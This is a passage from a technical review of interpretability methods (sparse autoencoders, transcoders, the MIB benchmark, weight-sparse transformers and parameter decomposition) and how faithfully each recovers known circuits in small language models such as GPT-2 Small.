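In over-splitting, roughly the opposite problem, the task SAEs used ten or more features to represent the order of the names, which has only two values. Each feature was active on a small group of sentences with the same name order, and the groups had no clear meaning. SAEs trained from different starting points or on different sentences shared more of these features than expected by chance, so over-fitting is not the only cause.

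The loss itself can favour splitting. Makelov and colleagues generated artificial activations from two overlapping clouds of points in 100 dimensions. The natural dictionary has one feature per cloud, but a dictionary of 1,000 randomly chosen features, suitably scaled, had a lower loss at every penalty strength they tried. Their estimates suggest that more data would not change this. A lower loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a dictionary is closer to the model's variables.

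### Transcoders on the year-comparison task

For the year-comparison task, Dunefsky and colleagues replaced MLP 10 in GPT-2 Small with a transcoder and ran the model on prompts with all 100 possible start years. The features whose strength varied most across these prompts tended to be active for a range of start years and to raise the logits of later years. Their strongest connections through head 9.1 led back to features for two-digit numbers, even when computed from the weights alone. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers. The result also agrees with the published role of head 9.1.

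The researchers then ranked the transcoder's features and the MLP's original neurons by how much they varied, and kept only the top few of each. Fewer than 24 features preserved more of the model's performance than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance because that feature raised the logits of all years about equally. Even the complete transcoder didn't match the original MLP.

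So the transcoder gives a shorter but less accurate description of MLP 10. The size of its advantage is uncertain because variation is an imperfect measure of importance. Hanna and colleagues had already obtained a rough version of the greater-than comparison from just ten neurons, chosen by their effect on the output.

A larger test gave less tidy results. For Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company trained a cross-layer transcoder on all of GPT-2 Small, with 49,152 features in each of the 12 layers, or 589,824 in total. They built an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and took the 16 features that contributed most to each of the ten likeliest answers. They then changed the start year and measured how these features affected the logits. These are some of the clearest ones:

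| Feature | Start years it responds to | End years it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Top contributor to "18" | little difference between years | above 12, and especially above 60 |
| Narrow range | 6 to 14 | about 10 to 30 |
| Single year | only 11 | around 11 |
| Small numbers | below 27 | low numbers, contrary to the task |
| Parity | odd years | even numbers |
| Next digit | mostly years ending in 1 | numbers ending in 2 |

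The transcoder recovered relevant features without the long series of patching experiments that Hanna and colleagues needed. But the main property of the original neurons was that their effects changed with the start year, and several of the leading features lacked it. For example, the feature that contributed most to "18" would raise the logit of "62" even when the start year was 90.

### Why the leading features ignored the start year

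Goodfire suggests that the measurement may partly explain the result, because it tests each feature alone while the model combines them. A feature that always favors high numbers could work together with others that suppress years before the start year. The measurement was also designed for neurons, which each write one vector, whereas a cross-layer feature writes a vector at each of several layers. Adding these vectors up ignores what later layers do with them.

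The choice of prompt seems a more likely cause. Goodfire acknowledges that using several prompts might have removed some distracting features. The start year 1711 is a particularly weak choice because 88 of the 100 possible endings are later than 11, so almost any feature that favours large numbers will help. Dunefsky and colleagues chose features that varied with the start year. Much of the contrast between the two studies could therefore come from how they selected features, and little from the type of transcoder.

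Selection explains the very narrow features less convincingly. A feature that responds only to 11 looks like an entry in a lookup table, and there may be similar features for other years. The transcoder may have split one gradual comparison into many special cases, much as the SAEs split the order of the names. Or the model itself may use something like a table, a possibility Hanna and colleagues could not rule out.

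The parity feature is easier to accept as a real property of the model. Language models commonly represent numbers with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and Goodfire also found a feature that favours multiples of five. Neither feature helps much in choosing a later year, but the model could represent these properties anyway. Goodfire interprets the parity feature more broadly as a general representation of opposites, because it is also active before the second half of phrases such as "pros and cons". That interpretation is speculative, since one feature could have two unrelated uses.

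Goodfire measured contributions but did not intervene on the features. A better test would select features across many start years and then swap their strengths between prompts. If the features represent the start year, the predicted end years should shift to match.

### A benchmark for circuits and variables

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB*, is designed to compare methods on the same tasks, models and inputs. Its tasks include the name task, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. The benchmark has two tracks.

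The circuit track compares methods for finding important parts and connections. For a circuit C, the full model N and the empty circuit ∅, the faithfulness score is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference. The benchmark measures this for circuits of many sizes, then summarises the results in two ways. One is the average of f, which rewards circuits that do the task well. The other is the average distance between f and 1, which rewards circuits that behave like the full model. If f were 1.2 at every size, the first measure would be 1.2 and the second 0.2. Earlier studies often mixed these aims, and the difference matters for the name circuit, where leaving out the negative name movers improves performance but misrepresents the model.

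Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, the average distance of f from 1 was 0.03 for its circuits, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports further gains from combining several methods and from discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples. One combined method raised the average of f on this task from 1.85 to 2.43. Since both figures are well above 1, many of these circuits must favour the right name more strongly than the full model does.

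The circuit track did not test dictionary features. They appear in the variable track, where a method must find the part of an activation that holds a given variable, and interchange interventions test whether it has. For SAEs, the benchmark used large public dictionaries and trained a mask to select the relevant features. It did the same for principal components and for the plain coordinates of the activation, which the benchmark calls neurons. Distributed alignment search learned its own directions. The table shows the percentage of successful swaps in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers:

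| Variable | Alignment search | Plain coordinates | Principal components | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right choice, simple questions | 78 | 57 | 65 | 56 | 49 |
| The right choice itself, simple questions | 90 | 85 | 49 | 74 | 74 |
| Position of the right choice, science questions | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 47 |
| Continent of a city | 69 | 64 | 65 | 64 | 52 |
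| Whether to carry a one in addition | 52 | 52 | 47 | 41 | 35 |

SAE features isolated these variables no better than plain coordinates did. This is surprising because the coordinates of the residual stream should have no special meaning. The comparison is not entirely fair to SAEs, though. The score doesn't measure how few features are used or whether people can interpret them, and a mask can combine any number of coordinates. The result therefore doesn't show that single coordinates are as meaningful as SAE features.

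Later results were no better for SAEs. In Arad and colleagues' baseline scores, SAE features averaged below plain coordinates in all 12 comparisons across Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The new entries in this track extended alignment search with non-linear functions, and one of them raised the average for the continent of a city in Llama from 75% to 84%. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may be computing the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, the problem that Sutter and colleagues proved for unrestricted maps.

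Neither study reports SAE results on the name task, so they don't directly repeat the tests by Makelov and colleagues. *MIB* does show that the name circuit's two signals can be partly separated by head, with position assigned to S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the name itself to head 8.10. Separating the signals by directions within the heads worked better.

Another possible explanation for the weak results is that single directions are the wrong unit. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the activation space into up to 32,000 regions instead. They model an activation in region k as

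x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

where μ_k is the region's centre, the ten columns of W_k are the main directions of variation around it, z gives the position along them, and ε is noise. Like an SAE, this model learns without being told which variables to look for. On the benchmark's variable track it outperformed SAEs. It also did better than masked coordinates in five of eight cases, and often came close to alignment search. Some of the SAEs' shortfall may therefore come from the assumption that every feature has one direction throughout the space, and less of it from the lack of supervision.

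### Is the dictionary wrong, or the human variable?

A dictionary whose features don't match the researchers' variables may still describe the model correctly. Makelov and colleagues give several hypothetical examples for the name task. In one, the model represents "Mary" as a large feature for female names plus a small correction. Comparing either feature's direction with the supervised direction could make the dictionary look bad, but an experimenter could still change the name by exchanging two features instead of one.

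A less convenient dictionary might have features for overlapping pairs of names, such as Anna and Beth, Beth and Carl, and Carl and Anna. "Beth" would then be the sum of the first two features. If all three names are equally common, the first feature has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 for "Beth", so its F1 score is only 0.67. Makelov and colleagues think their SAEs resembled this arrangement more than the others they considered. At the extreme, a dictionary could have a separate feature for every combination of names and order. It would not separate the variables at all, because changing one would mean replacing the whole description.

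A low F1 score or a mismatched direction is therefore weak evidence against a dictionary. Poor control is stronger evidence, because the search could use any features. If the SAEs had only divided up the names in an unfamiliar way, a few changes should usually have been enough. The web-text SAEs often needed 32, so they did not separate the variables in any compact form. The human variables also have good independent support here, since exchanging one supervised feature usually changed the model's prediction as intended.

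The dictionary can also be right where the human description is wrong. In work by Kissane and colleagues, SAE features cast doubt on the idea that the name circuit's position signal encodes a distance. A test that treated "distance" as the correct answer would not have revealed this.

In the benchmark, alignment search succeeded far more often with the position of the right choice than SAE features did on the same activations, so the information was probably there and the dictionary failed to isolate it. Every method did poorly on the carried one, which makes the variable itself suspect. The model may add without carrying, or store the carry in a form that no linear method can isolate. Success with alignment search is not conclusive, because a learned direction can be a parasite feature.

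In the year-comparison task, Goodfire's features for parity and single years could be products of the training method, or they could belong to a part of the mechanism that Hanna and colleagues did not find. The human account of the circuit is too incomplete to tell which. Researchers know which MLPs compare the years but not how these MLPs use the start year, and no one has validated a supervised dictionary for this task as Makelov and colleagues did for names.

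## Sparse weights and parameter decomposition tested on known circuits

Feature dictionaries describe what a network's activations contain, but not how the weights compute them. The weights of an ordinary model are hard to read directly because almost every neuron connects to every dimension of the residual stream. To make weights easier to read, researchers have tried either training models with very few connections or rewriting an existing model's weights as a sum of simpler parts.

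### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero, keeping gradually fewer as training progressed. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many of them.

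The nodes in their circuits are much smaller than heads. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head (a single coordinate of its queries, keys or values), or one dimension of the stream that a component reads or writes. An edge is a single nonzero weight. The smallest MLP circuit, in which one neuron reads from one dimension and writes to one, has three nodes and two edges.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations of some code. In one, the model must end a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it must follow a variable's name with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether the variable began as a set or a string. For each task, they used pruning to look for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The pruning method learned which nodes to keep and fixed the others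 at their average activation over the training text.

The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same loss on ordinary code. Ablating only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to approach the efficiency of dense models. Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but the researchers found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

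### Closing strings and counting brackets

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies the second neuron's sign, which distinguishes the two kinds.

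Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the query is 6 and the key is 1 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The opening mark then gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 9), or 98%, of the attention. If it is a single quote with a value of −1, the head writes −0.98, which makes a single closing quote more likely.

The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think someone might be able to find such a circuit from the weights alone, without examples of the task.

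In the bracket-counting task, the model has to close a flat list with "]" and a nested list with "]]". The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three dimensions of the residual stream, and a head in layer 2 adds these up as its value. The head's queries are close to zero, so it attends equally to all tokens and writes their average value, which measures nesting depth. A head in layer 4 uses this average as its query, so it attends to the list and raises the logit of "]]" only if the average is high enough.

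An average depends on the length of the text, so the circuit should make predictable mistakes. In this invented example, the threshold is 0.07:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | ] | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ]] | ]] |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ] | ]] |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ]] | ] |

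Gao and colleagues found both mistakes in the trained model. The failure on long lists occurred in the complete and pruned models, and it closely followed the size of the average. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

The third circuit Gao and colleagues interpreted tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. An early head copies the variable's name to the `set()` that follows it. When the name appears again, a later head matches on the name and fetches `set()`. They are less certain of this account, but it has the same form as induction, so the lookup operation appears again in a model trained under very different constraints.

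These three cases are favourable because the researchers chose tasks whose circuits looked simple, spent about a day on each circuit, and removed some leftover nodes by hand. The bracket circuit's channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the components left out of the simple account add another 1,217. Some nodes in circuits for more complex tasks also had several functions.

### When pruning invents the circuit

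*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits for matching a pronoun to a name and for a simplified version of the name task. The advantage was smaller and less consistent on a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark.

Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the model should continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The nonsense task needed a larger circuit than the ordinary pronoun task, which took about ten nodes, but a method that reveals only real mechanisms should not have found a circuit for it.

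The simplified name task shows how pruning can select the wrong mechanism. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", for Leo. Drori pruned on sentences with one male and one female name, where a circuit can succeed by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name or the one that doesn't match the second. The opposite-of-the-second-name rule always fails when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it can't simply have been following that rule. But many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences.

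In another case, a head in the full model attended strongly to the name, but its pruned version attended equally to every token. The pruned head still worked because its remaining value channels were active mainly on names. The pruned circuit was readable and accurate, but it omitted how the full model finds the name.

Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Drori also replaced pruned nodes with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Zeros usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that averages would have been more faithful. Patching experiments also support the string and bracket circuits, and the bracket circuit correctly predicted new mistakes. The 16-fold difference in size is less certain because it depends entirely on which circuits pruning finds.

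### Describing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing a task. They set a single MLP weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for those places. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and computed

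recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_intact) / (L_ablated − L_intact)

where L is the loss. Suppose the loss is 2.000 in the intact model, 2.010 without the weight, and 2.002 with the weight restored where the rule applies. The recovery is 0.8. If restoring it everywhere else gives 2.009, the recovery there is only 0.1. A rule passes if the first figure is at least 0.75 and the second at most 0.25, provided it applies to no more than half of all positions. The last condition excludes rules such as "always".

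| Model | Weights with a passing rule, same text | Weights with a reliable rule, new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The drop between the two columns shows how easily a rule can fit the text it was based on. The difference between the sparse and dense models remains, but dense models could still have simple mechanisms that are spread over many weights. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does, and most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable rule.

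### Splitting existing weights into parts

Parameter decomposition looks for simple mechanisms that spread over many weights. It rewrites each weight matrix as a sum,

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each part has rank one, which means that it reads the input along one direction, v_c, and writes along one direction, u_c. For example,

(2 1; 0 1) = (2 0; 0 0) + (0 1; 0 1)

where a semicolon separates the rows. For the input (3, 0), the matrix gives (6, 0). The second part contributes nothing, so this input needs only the first. Many other sums give the same matrix, and the method needs a criterion for choosing among them. It can also use more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, to allow for superposition.

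*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits a model's weights into parts so that each input needs as few of them as possible and any combination of the others can be removed. A small network estimates the importance g of each part on each input, from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1, so a part with g = 0 may be kept, removed or shrunk by any amount. Training penalises both changes in the model's output and high values of g.

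Testing any combination of removals matters because parts can cancel each other out. Suppose one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that only removes all the supposedly unneeded parts together would discard both. The stricter test also covers removing each part alone, which changes the logit by 3, so it keeps both. In the name circuit, the name movers and negative heads partly cancel in this way.

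*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including the harder ones, on which an earlier method had performed poorly. The earlier method stored every part at the size of the whole network, and researchers had to specify in advance how many parts each input should use.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) tested the approach on induction. The paper trained a two-layer attention-only transformer, with one head per layer, on sequences in which a special marker appears twice. The model has to repeat the token that followed the first marker. The decomposition recovered the expected two steps. Each head's query, key and value matrices needed one part apiece, except the second head's value matrix. It needed 11 parts, about five of them at a time, probably because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

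The parts were also active at the right positions. For example, the second head's query part was active at the final marker, and its key part was active at the token after the first marker. This task is easier than general induction because the second head only has to recognise tokens that follow one particular marker. A head that matches any token would presumably need many more query and key parts. The decomposition reproduced the second head's attention almost exactly but the first head's much less closely, perhaps because most positions in the first layer have no effect on the answer.

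### A language model under adversarial ablation

Random ablation is unlikely to find the most damaging combination among thousands of parts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore added an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the supposedly unneeded parts whose removal changes the output most. They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition has about 10,000 parts in use, of which an average of 205 are needed for each token.

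The method used no more parts when given up to four times as many, whereas transcoders used almost all of their extra capacity. This is an advantage over dictionaries, because SAEs split the order of names into too many features.

The description is still incomplete. The model's loss rises from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02 when only the parts marked as needed remain, a level the original model reached after about a tenth of its training. A stronger adversary can also make the decomposition fail. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search to 40 after 320.

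The first case study is "The princess lost her crown", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the parts needed for this prediction, once with an adversary and once without:

| Parts counted as needed | Probability of "her" with only these parts | Probability of "her" under adversarial ablation of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 150, found with an adversary | 1.000 | 0.443 |
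| 6, found without one | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |

The six parts form two understandable pathways. One carries information about female gender from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer. The other starts from the verb and raises the logits of pronouns. The same pathways stand out in the larger graph. But the six parts gave "her" a much higher probability than the complete model did, which is a warning sign. They leave out whatever supports other continuations, and they don't explain how the model limits the probability of those continuations.

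A parallel search on "The prince lost his crown" also found six parts. When run on the princess sentence, these parts predicted "his". In the complete model, removing the part that writes the female information at "lost" made "his" the most likely word. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something contradicts them. Describing the parts only as "a circuit for gender" would not have led to this useful prediction.

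In the other case study, the model predicts ">" after "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. The search with an adversary kept 158 parts. Attention in the second layer moves information about the opening bracket to "v", where it helps form a third-layer query that matches an opening bracket or similar mark. The two layers therefore compose through queries, as the S-inhibition heads and name movers do in the name circuit. Two MLP parts specifically promote ">". Removing both reduced the probability of ">" to 0.046 and shifted the model's prediction towards other symbols, including other closing brackets.

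A search without an adversary kept only 14 parts. Tests on the second layer's attention show the weakness of this search. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the relevant parts from the complete model, the probability of ">" fell to 0.015. When they kept only the 158-part graph minus those same parts, the probability stayed near 1. An experimenter who ran only the second test would conclude that the second layer's attention doesn't matter.

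A comment on Drori's post reports similar problems in pruned graphs and recommends removing random or adversarially chosen subsets. It is unclear how strong the adversary should be. In a large model, it can combine many weak effects that would otherwise almost never occur together, so a description that is good enough for most purposes can fail the test. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness to the ablations researchers are likely to perform, which is sensible but makes the list of needed parts depend on the intended use.

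### The attention head as a unit

The decomposition also gives a way to describe attention without assuming that each head has one job. A query part and a key part each read from the stream along a single direction, but they can write into the query and key spaces of all heads in their layer. The attention score in head h is the sum

score_h(i, j) = Σ_{c,d} (v_c · x_i) (u_cʰ · R u_dʰ) (v_d · x_j)

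over query parts c and key parts d. Here u_cʰ is what part c writes in head h, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between positions i and j.

In the second layer of the 67-million-parameter model, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so it looks like an ordinary previous-token head. Several other heads in the layer also attend to that token. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one query part and one key part account for this behaviour in all of these heads. Removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing other query parts had no visible effect.

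The same query part also pairs with a different key part, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and similar tokens. This pair makes some heads attend to nearby boundaries and one head attend to boundaries much further back. Heads can therefore share a behaviour and take part in more than one. This would explain why a single label describes a head only loosely, as with the doubtful "previous-token" head in Pythia-160M.

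However, the evidence for a single distributed operation is limited, because the two parts behind previous-token attention are active on 97% and nearly 100% of tokens and so act much like constants. Several heads could each need a constant query for different purposes, and training would favor combining those queries because it penalizes one active part less than five. The heads also seem to copy mostly different information from the tokens they attend to, so they share the mechanism that determines where they attend but not the whole computation.

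Other behaviours are more concentrated. A query part that detects phrases such as "it is" and "there are" acts mainly in one head and less in a second. The string-closing circuit uses one query–key channel and one value channel, so the useful unit there is smaller than a head.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested a related method on the name circuit. Each of their weight parts switches on together with one feature of a sparse dictionary, and training makes the parts reproduce the output of the matrix they come from. They decomposed all 72 weight matrices in GPT-2 Small's layers and looked for the known steps:

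| Head and published role | Parts found | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, duplicate-token | Output part for repeated names and tokens | Among the strongest inputs to the value parts of 8.6 |
| 5.5, induction | Query part for names, key part for tokens after names | Removing the pair suppresses the induction attention pattern |
| 8.6, S-inhibition | A query part and a key part | Removing the pair greatly weakens the head's attention to the repeated name |

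The connections agree with the published circuit, in which the heads that detect repetition feed the S-inhibition heads' values. The parts also add detail, although some are broader than one would like. For example, head 5.5 has a part for tokens after any name but none specific to the token after "John". Cao and colleagues knew which heads to examine, so they checked that the parts can express the known circuit but did not discover it independently.

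These results show that an attention head is a poor unit of function but still a necessary part of the description. The softmax acts separately in each head, so query and key parts compete for attention only within a head, and one could not predict where the model attends from a list of parts without their heads. A description that listed only heads would miss that several of them share one query. It would also lead an experimenter to underestimate previous-token attention, because the other heads keep working when the most obvious one is ablated.

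### Larger models and cheaper methods

Cao and colleagues also compared their method with adversarial decomposition on one matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model four texts that activated a part and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Model | Cao and colleagues' method | Adversarial decomposition |
|---|---|---|
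| GPT-2 Small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

On the two larger models, the judge rated the adversarial method's parts no more coherent than random groups of texts. This is compatible with the results on the 67-million-parameter model, where Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all the layers together and found parts about as coherent as transcoder features once they ignored parts of very low importance. Ignoring such parts did not fix the problem on the larger models. The method may need more tuning there, but for now we can't assume that it scales.

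Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) had similar difficulty in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. The original adversarial method could not match their other replacements for a single GPT-2 Small matrix closely enough for a fair comparison, so they used a modified version.

Their own, much simpler method approximates a weight matrix as a product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few dimensions and writes to a few. A standard fitting procedure finds the two matrices from a small sample of activations, or from the weights alone, without training a separate network.

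Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix at a time in GPT-2 Small and tested the model on four tasks: year comparison, the name task, completing Python documentation, and choosing gendered pronouns. They kept the units with the highest estimated contribution to each task and set the rest to their average activation. At equal accuracy before pruning, their circuits needed fewer connections than those from transcoders or the modified adversarial method. This was also true for Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters.

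Counting connections inherently favours sparse units. The matrix in the main GPT-2 experiment links 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so each unit in a dense factorisation has 3,840 connections regardless of its function. As expected, two exact but dense factorisations needed more connections than the sparse one. These circuits also cover only one matrix and leave the rest of the model intact, so they provide little information about the whole mechanism.

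There is some evidence that the units are meaningful. Yan and colleagues inspected the two most important units in each of three layers of a year-comparison circuit spanning all the MLP output matrices. On unrelated text, four of the six responded to numbers, quantities or measurements. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the units compare two years.

### Ordinary mechanisms or simpler ones

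A sparse model may learn the same mechanisms as a dense one in a more readable form, or it may learn simpler mechanisms because the sparsity constraint rules out the usual ones. The most interesting evidence for the first possibility is that a surprising prediction from the sparse circuit, failure on long lists, also held in dense models. But dense models could fail for other reasons, and Gao and colleagues did not trace the averaging step inside them.

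They tried a more direct comparison with bridges, which are learned maps between the activations of a dense model and a sparse one. They trained a sparse model and its bridges together, so that a computation could start in either model, cross to the other at any layer, and still give nearly the dense model's predictions. They then changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. In a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, the dense model's predictions changed in the right direction but less strongly.

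The bridges show that a change with a clear meaning in the sparse model can control the dense one, but not that the dense model reaches its answer by the same steps. The change could act through a parasite feature, especially since training explicitly optimized the two models to work together. A stronger test would be to swap several intermediate variables and check that each swap has the same effect in both models.

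Yan and colleagues' results suggest that some of the apparent simplicity doesn't require sparse training. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small with sparse products, then retrained the nonzero values. The loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained sparsely from the start with about the same number of nonzero weights. The two models' circuits needed broadly similar numbers of connections on the year-comparison and pronoun tasks. Both models kept about a third of their weights, far more than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, so the results are only partly comparable. The retraining could also have changed the original mechanisms.

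The choice of test may affect the size of a circuit as much as the choice of model does. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the dense 67-million-parameter model needed 14 parts to close a bracket when they pruned without an adversary, and 158 when they pruned with one. The 14 parts are close to the 12 nodes a sparse model needed to close a string. The tasks and units differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the elevenfold change from the ablation alone is nearly as large as the 16-fold difference between sparse and dense models. Drori proposes repeating the sparse-dense comparison with a pruning method that passes a stricter test of faithfulness. If the sparse models' circuits grew as much as the bracket graph did, a good part of their simplicity would have come from the pruning.
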